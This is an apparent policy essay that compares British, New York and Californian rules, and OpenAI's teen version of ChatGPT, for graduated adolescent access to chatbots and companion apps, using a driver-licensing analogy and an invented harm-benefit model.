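In a 2011 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Scott Masten and colleagues compared fatal crashes across American states from 1986 to 2007. Where a graduated driver licensing programme restricted both night driving and passengers, the fatal crash rate was 26% lower among 16-year-olds than where there was no programme, but 12% higher among 18-year-olds. They found no significant difference for ages 16 to 19 taken together.

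They suggested two explanations. Most states apply the stages only to under-18s, so a teenager who waits until 18 can get a full licence without supervised practice. Those who go through the stages may also learn less than they would alone, because a parent in the passenger seat makes some of the decisions. The finding is uncertain, because states differ in many ways besides their licensing laws, and a 2015 pooled analysis led by Masten found fewer crashes at 16 and 17 but no clear change at 18 or 19. Still, a scheme that mainly delays driving may delay some deaths rather than prevent them.

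New Jersey applies its graduated licensing restrictions to new drivers up to the age of 21. An equivalent rule for chatbots would tie some safeguards to having a new account rather than to being a minor. An 18-year-old opening a companion app for the first time could start with a night-time cut-off and break reminders, which he could turn off at any time.

### What a learner stage for chatbots would teach

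A learner stage makes most sense when a technology takes skill to use well, as general-purpose assistants do. Adolescents need to learn to check a confident answer against another source, notice when a chatbot has merely agreed with them, try an algebra problem before asking for the solution, and recognise when a question is better suited to a doctor or a friend. A teacher could supervise some of this, for example by having a class look for mistakes in a chatbot's essay.

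A learner driver who misjudges a corner finds out at once, whereas a girl who believes a chatbot's false claim about her health may never discover the mistake. A learner version of the chatbot would have to help users notice such mistakes, for instance by showing sources or making them attempt an answer first. The tutor in the Turkish mathematics trial worked in a similar way but did not raise exam scores, so a learner stage may not teach much.

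It is unclear what a learner stage for companion apps would teach, since understanding that a character is artificial seems to protect users so little. An intermediate stage could instead limit the riskiest conditions, such as long sessions and use after midnight, much as licensing laws limit night driving. Legislators know that night driving is dangerous because police record the time of every serious crash. Nobody keeps such records for companion apps, so legislators would have to choose the restricted hours using research on sleep and how tiredness affects decisions.

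### Britain's two approaches

Britain treats chatbots and social media differently. In its progress statement of June 2026, the UK government said that it would keep under-18s off chatbots whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships. People will be able to use general-purpose chatbots without an age check, and will have to prove that they are 18 only to unlock sexually explicit features.

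In July the government added compulsory breaks for under-18s using chatbots. It has not decided how long or how frequent they will be, and will ask a panel of experts. Chatbots typically used in business or customer service will be exempt. The rule is hard to reconcile with the promise of access without age checks, because a company with no idea which users are under 18 would have to interrupt everyone.

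The UK government says that if regulation and safety measures fail, it will consider banning children from particular chatbots that give harmful mental health advice. Trying these first is sensible, provided someone decides in advance what would count as failure.

Britain plans graduated access to social media only from 16, after a ban for younger users. Self (2026), in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*, reports that the ban will start on 26 May 2027. Users aged 16 and 17 will begin with an overnight block, silent notifications, no autoplay and no personalised feed, but they may change all of these settings. The government wants to avoid a "cliff-edge" at 16. A British 14-year-old will therefore be able to talk to a non-sexual companion character, with breaks, but not post on Instagram.

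Two studies support the plans, and both concern social media. The first is the government's small four-week trial of a daily limit, a curfew and the removal of social media apps, which involved around 300 teenagers. Researchers interviewed them and their parents before and after. Teenagers generally reported sleeping and concentrating better and feeling calmer. The curfew became routine within a week or two and interfered least with friendships, but it hardly changed daytime use. Some participants felt cut off from their friends, and some tried to get round the restrictions.

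The government tested a curfew from 9pm to 7am but chose one from midnight to 6am, reasoning that older teenagers go to bed later. The later curfew would not affect a 16-year-old who already stops using their phone at 11:30pm.

In the second study, Ofcom gave people a mock social media platform with safety settings already on. By the end, 95% of people in each age group (adults, 16- and 17-year-olds, and 13- to 15-year-olds) had kept them. The government concluded that a compulsory curfew might be unnecessary and disproportionate. It accepts that people may behave differently on a real platform. The difference could be large, because a mock platform has no friends on it and no chatbot character that says it misses the user. The few people who switch off a real safeguard may also be the ones who most need it.

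Officials who set a default that nearly everyone keeps are deciding for nearly everyone, so they need almost as good a reason as they would for a compulsory rule. Owen, the 17-year-old with a companion app, could still lift a default cut-off in the middle of the night. Letting him change the setting at any time, but delaying the change until the next morning, would prevent that.

### New York's list of features

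New York's new law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bars chatbots from offering twelve features to anyone under 18 from 1 January 2027. Few people would defend some of these features, such as encouraging a child to self-harm or to keep conversations secret.

Other items affect ordinary use. A chatbot must not suggest that it is a fictional human character, so on a literal reading a 16-year-old could not practise ordering lunch in French from an invented waiter. The British government cites language practice as a possible benefit of human-like chatbots. A chatbot must not present anything as its personal opinion, even when the user asks for one. It also must not use personal details from earlier sessions, so if Ruth, the 15-year-old with a muscle condition, tells her assistant on Monday that typing tires her, it cannot take this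 into account on Tuesday.

The same list applies to a seven-year-old and to Owen, and all of it stops applying at 18. The features also stay off for anyone whose age the company has not checked. A company can rely on a user's own statement of her age only if she says she is a minor. Companies must offer more than one way to prove adulthood, including at least one that does not need government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. An adult who refuses every check can still use an assistant that answers questions without flattering him.

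### California's limits and defaults

California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. The law keeps the July draft's limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent with a linked account can change. This protects teenagers whom no adult supervises, but Ruth, who may need an assistant for a whole school day, would depend on her parents to link an account and raise the limits. The daily limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager could spend two hours on one company's chatbot and two on another's.

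The signed text of SB 1119 is less strict than the draft in several ways. The draft would have required conversations to be deleted after 48 hours. Under the final law, chatbots will by default not carry memories from one conversation to the next, and users aged 16 and over may return to stored conversations. The draft would also have made companies alert linked parents to any substantial risk of serious harm. Under the final law, when there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the company must either alert the parent, unless that could endanger the child, or put the child directly in touch with a crisis line. Once the company knows that a child has seriously self-harmed, it must tell a parent if practicable, with no exception for cases where this could endanger the child.

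The law also lists 14 things that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent, including simulated romantic interest and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. It targets praise only when it is excessive and out of proportion, so a tutoring chatbot can still tell a pupil that she has done well. It expressly protects age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. These qualifications give companies more room to argue than New York's law does, but they also make the chatbot more useful to adolescents.

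### One version for ages 13 to 17

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, before either state had acted. According to Euronews' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens with new safety guardrails* (2026), the service has protections for users aged 13 to 17 and came out amid concern that teenagers rely emotionally on chatbots. It is probably the largest trial of a middle tier so far, since ChatGPT is the chatbot American teenagers use most.

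Critics of OpenAI's teenage version of its chatbot mostly accept the idea of such a version but doubt that this one works. Common Sense Media's testers found that alerts to parents often failed to arrive, and Torney and Radesky think that parental controls will not reach most families. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that its chatbot had harmed children and deceived adults. The best evidence of whether the teenage version works would come from comparing how it and the ordinary version reply to the same young users in trouble. OpenAI is well placed to make this comparison, and outsiders could repeat it with test accounts.

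OpenAI supported California's law, arguing in a letter to the governor that "AI is not social media" and praising legislators for preserving teenagers' access, including responsible uses of memory. OpenAI already has a version for teenagers, so it gains from a law that requires its competitors to build one.

| Scheme | Who is restricted | What changes | Who can lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
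| Britain, chatbots | Under-18s | No sexual content, compulsory breaks | Nobody before 18 |
| Britain, social media | Under-16s | No accounts | Nobody before 16 |
| Britain, social media | Ages 16 and 17 | Night-time block, no autoplay or personalised feed | The teenager |
| New York | Under-18s and unchecked adults | Twelve features removed | Nobody before 18, then an age check |
| California | Under-18s | Time limits, no memory, 14 behaviours to prevent | A parent, for the time limits and memory |
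| ChatGPT for Teens | Ages 13 to 17 | Separate version with added protections | A linked parent adjusts some settings |

For chatbots, these schemes are less graduated than the name suggests. Apart from small changes at 16 in California, each applies one set of rules to all minors until they turn 18. Britain has worried about a cliff-edge for social media, where the rules change abruptly at a set age, but it is developing chatbot rules that would create one.

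### When a middle tier beats both extremes

In the earlier invented example of 1,000 adolescents of each age from 13 to 17, 2,950 could use a companion app sensibly and 2,050 could not. The harm of shutting out one person who would cope is *c*, and the harm of letting in one who wouldn't is *h*. Open access does 2,050*h* of harm, and exclusion until 18 does 2,950*c* of harm.

If a restricted version leaves a quarter of the harm and users lose a quarter of the benefit, its total harm, counting the lost benefit, is 512.5*h* + 737.5*c*. It does less harm than open access if *h* is above about 0.48*c*, and less than exclusion if *h* is below about 4.3*c*. If *h* is 2*c*, for example, open access does 4,100*c* of harm, exclusion 2,950*c* and the restricted version about 1,760*c*.

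Near the ends of that range, an ordinary age limit of 14 or 17, with full access above it, does slightly better than the restricted version. The restricted version does better than every age limit from 13 to 18 when *h* is between about 0.52*c* and 3.8*c*.

A middle tier can also be useless. If it leaves a fraction *r* of the harm and removes a fraction *s* of the benefit, it beats open access when *s* × 2,950*c* is less than (1 − *r*) × 2,050*h*, and it beats exclusion when *r* × 2,050*h* is less than (1 − *s*) × 2,950*c*. Both conditions can hold for some value of *h* only if *r* + *s* is less than 1.

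If a government banned a random 40% of adolescents from using conversational AI, adolescents would on average lose 40% of the benefit, and 60% of the harm would remain. These two percentages add up to 100% whatever share is banned. A restricted version is therefore worse than a lottery between a ban and open access if the percentage of benefit it removes and the percentage of harm it leaves add up to more than 100%.

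For a general assistant, the fraction of harm that remains and the fraction of benefit lost could easily both be small, since a competent reply in a crisis takes nothing away from other users. A companion app is harder to improve in this way. If a rule against professing love left 15% of the harm but took away 90% of what users came for, the two fractions would add up to 1.05, and either open access or a ban would be better than the rule.

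The same method can give a different rule for each age. The table is again based on a restricted version assumed to remove three quarters of the harm and one quarter of the benefit.

| Age | Full access is best when *h* is | Restricted version is best when *h* is | Exclusion is best when *h* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | below 0.14*c* | 0.14*c* to 1.3*c* | above 1.3*c* |
| 14 | below 0.27*c* | 0.27*c* to 2.5*c* | above 2.5*c* |
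| 15 | below 0.5*c* | 0.5*c* to 4.5*c* | above 4.5*c* |
| 16 | below 1*c* | 1*c* to 9*c* | above 9*c* |
| 17 | below 1.9*c* | 1.9*c* to 17*c* | above 17*c* |

If *h* is 1.5*c*, the best scheme excludes 13-year-olds, gives 14- to 16-year-olds the restricted version, and gives 17-year-olds full access. Its total harm is 1,425*c*, compared with about 1,506*c* for giving everyone from 13 to 17 the restricted version and 1,950*c* for the best simple age limit. In this example, most of the reduction in harm comes from having a restricted version at all, and varying access by age adds only a little.

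### Loopholes in the definitions

Graduated access assumes that the rules reach the products that cause harm. Under Britain's social media plan, a platform can avoid the ban by dropping the features that trigger it, for instance by replacing an infinite feed with a simple one. This seems to be the rule working as intended rather than a loophole. Anna Sabine, a Liberal Democrat spokesperson whom Self quotes, calls the ban "riddled with loopholes" and complains that games such as Roblox have avoided age checks. Her complaint about games has some merit, though the government plans separate rules to stop strangers contacting under-16s in games.

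Britain's rule on sexual chatbots depends on a service's primary purpose. An app that advertises friendship and offers romance on request might avoid the outright ban, but it would still have to block sexual role-play for minors, a requirement that covers most of what the ban misses.

California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its exclusions include video game characters and stand-alone voice devices. The statute limits both exclusions. For example, it excludes game characters only if they talk about nothing but the game. Companies will test these limits; McQue found some already seeking exemptions for key products.

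New York's broad definition leaves fewer gaps but covers more harmless software. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that business groups objected to the scope of earlier drafts. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* listed homework tutors, reading aids and research assistants among the tools the definition would cover. The signed law exempts research tools and technical assistants only if they cannot answer on other topics. *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an industry warning that teenagers could lose tutoring tools.

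The law does not forbid tutoring, so a company that kept serving minors would have to remove only the twelve features. But it may not be able to tell which replies the law covers. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined. A cautious company might find it cheaper to exclude minors than to argue in court about whether "great question" counts as flattery. Regulators could reduce that risk by publishing examples of permitted replies.

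Sepe (2026), in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, a submission from a technology trade association, proposed covering only users under 13. This would avoid restricting teenagers' access, but it would also leave them without protection. It would change little for children under 13, because most services already bar them.

A rule about features can become a ban if it defines those features too broadly. Another California law, signed on the same day, requires social media companies to remove "addictive" features for under-16s or keep under-16s off their platforms. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the law's definition of "addictive" features is so broad that it would amount to a full ban.

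### Companies that grade themselves

California requires each company to assess the risks of its own chatbot, choose the tests and document how it reduced the dangers. For chatbots already on the market, the first independent audits are not due until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption helps startups, which had complained about the cost. But many companion apps come from small companies, and companions did far worse than general assistants in the crisis audit, so the first audits will tend to cover the safer products.

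The company hires and pays the auditor, but the law forbids tying payment to the result. The company sends the attorney general a summary and publishes a shorter one. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause, but the public cannot read it. The July draft would have required yearly audits and given researchers access to anonymised audit data, but the final law requires an audit every two years and has no provision for researchers.

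Families can sue, which gives companies a reason to take their own assessments seriously. Gizmodo reports that a late amendment limited these suits to cases where a child has suffered actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. This keeps out trivial claims, but it also prevents families from suing to get a dangerous chatbot fixed before it hurts someone.

Officials could check services more cheaply without access to company files. They could open accounts posing as 14-year-olds, run the same crisis scenarios on every service each month and publish the scores. New York's attorney general could test the twelve features in a similar way. Companies would learn to recognise standard scripts, so the testers would have to keep changing them.

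### False reassurance and migration

A parent who sees "for Teens" on an app may stop asking about it. Sabine warned of this "false sense of security" from Britain's social media ban, and a middle tier encourages the same mistake more directly because it is presented as suitable for teenagers. In the invented example, if parents relax so much that the restricted version leaves half the harm instead of a quarter, that version is better than both open access and exclusion until 18 only when *h* is between about 0.72*c* and 2.2*c*. Labels that state what testers found, and when, would mislead parents less than a general promise of safety.

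Some teenagers will also leave a restricted version for an unrestricted one. They have less reason to look elsewhere than teenagers under a ban, because the restricted version still helps with homework and answers most questions. The exceptions are those who came for the features it lacks. A teenager attached to a romantic character may find a version without romance no better than a ban, and the smaller apps he could turn to instead are the hardest to police.

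Britain has tried to answer this with enforcement. By June 2026 Ofcom had opened more than 100 investigations under the Online Safety Act and issued fines of more than £4 million. That is modest for so large an industry, but the new social media rules allow fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom will also have to report on how many children get round the social media ban in its first year. Nobody has promised a similar report on chatbots, and without one the government could not tell whether its milder chatbot rules had driven teenagers elsewhere.

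### Teenagers in poorer countries

A company can give teenagers in one country a safer version of its product and teenagers elsewhere the adult version. In August 2026 Meta reached a settlement in California that required new protections for young users, but only in the United States. The Oversight Board's *Teen Safety Online cannot become a Two-Tier System* (2026) warned that such arrangements create a "hierarchy of safety based on geography". The settlement concerned social media, but chatbot companies could do the same.

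The Oversight Board also warned against copying American rules in other countries without asking how they would work there. California's controls rely on parents having their own accounts, and age checks rely on people having documents. Neither may be the case in a household that shares one phone, where an alert meant for a mother could reach an uncle. Safeguards built into the chatbot's replies transfer better to other countries, provided that the company has tested them in the languages its users speak.

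California's law lets a company skip age checks if it gives every user the protections meant for children. This option could help in a country where many people have no identity document, because nobody would lose access for lack of one. But adults would have a two-hour daily limit until the company knew that they were not children.
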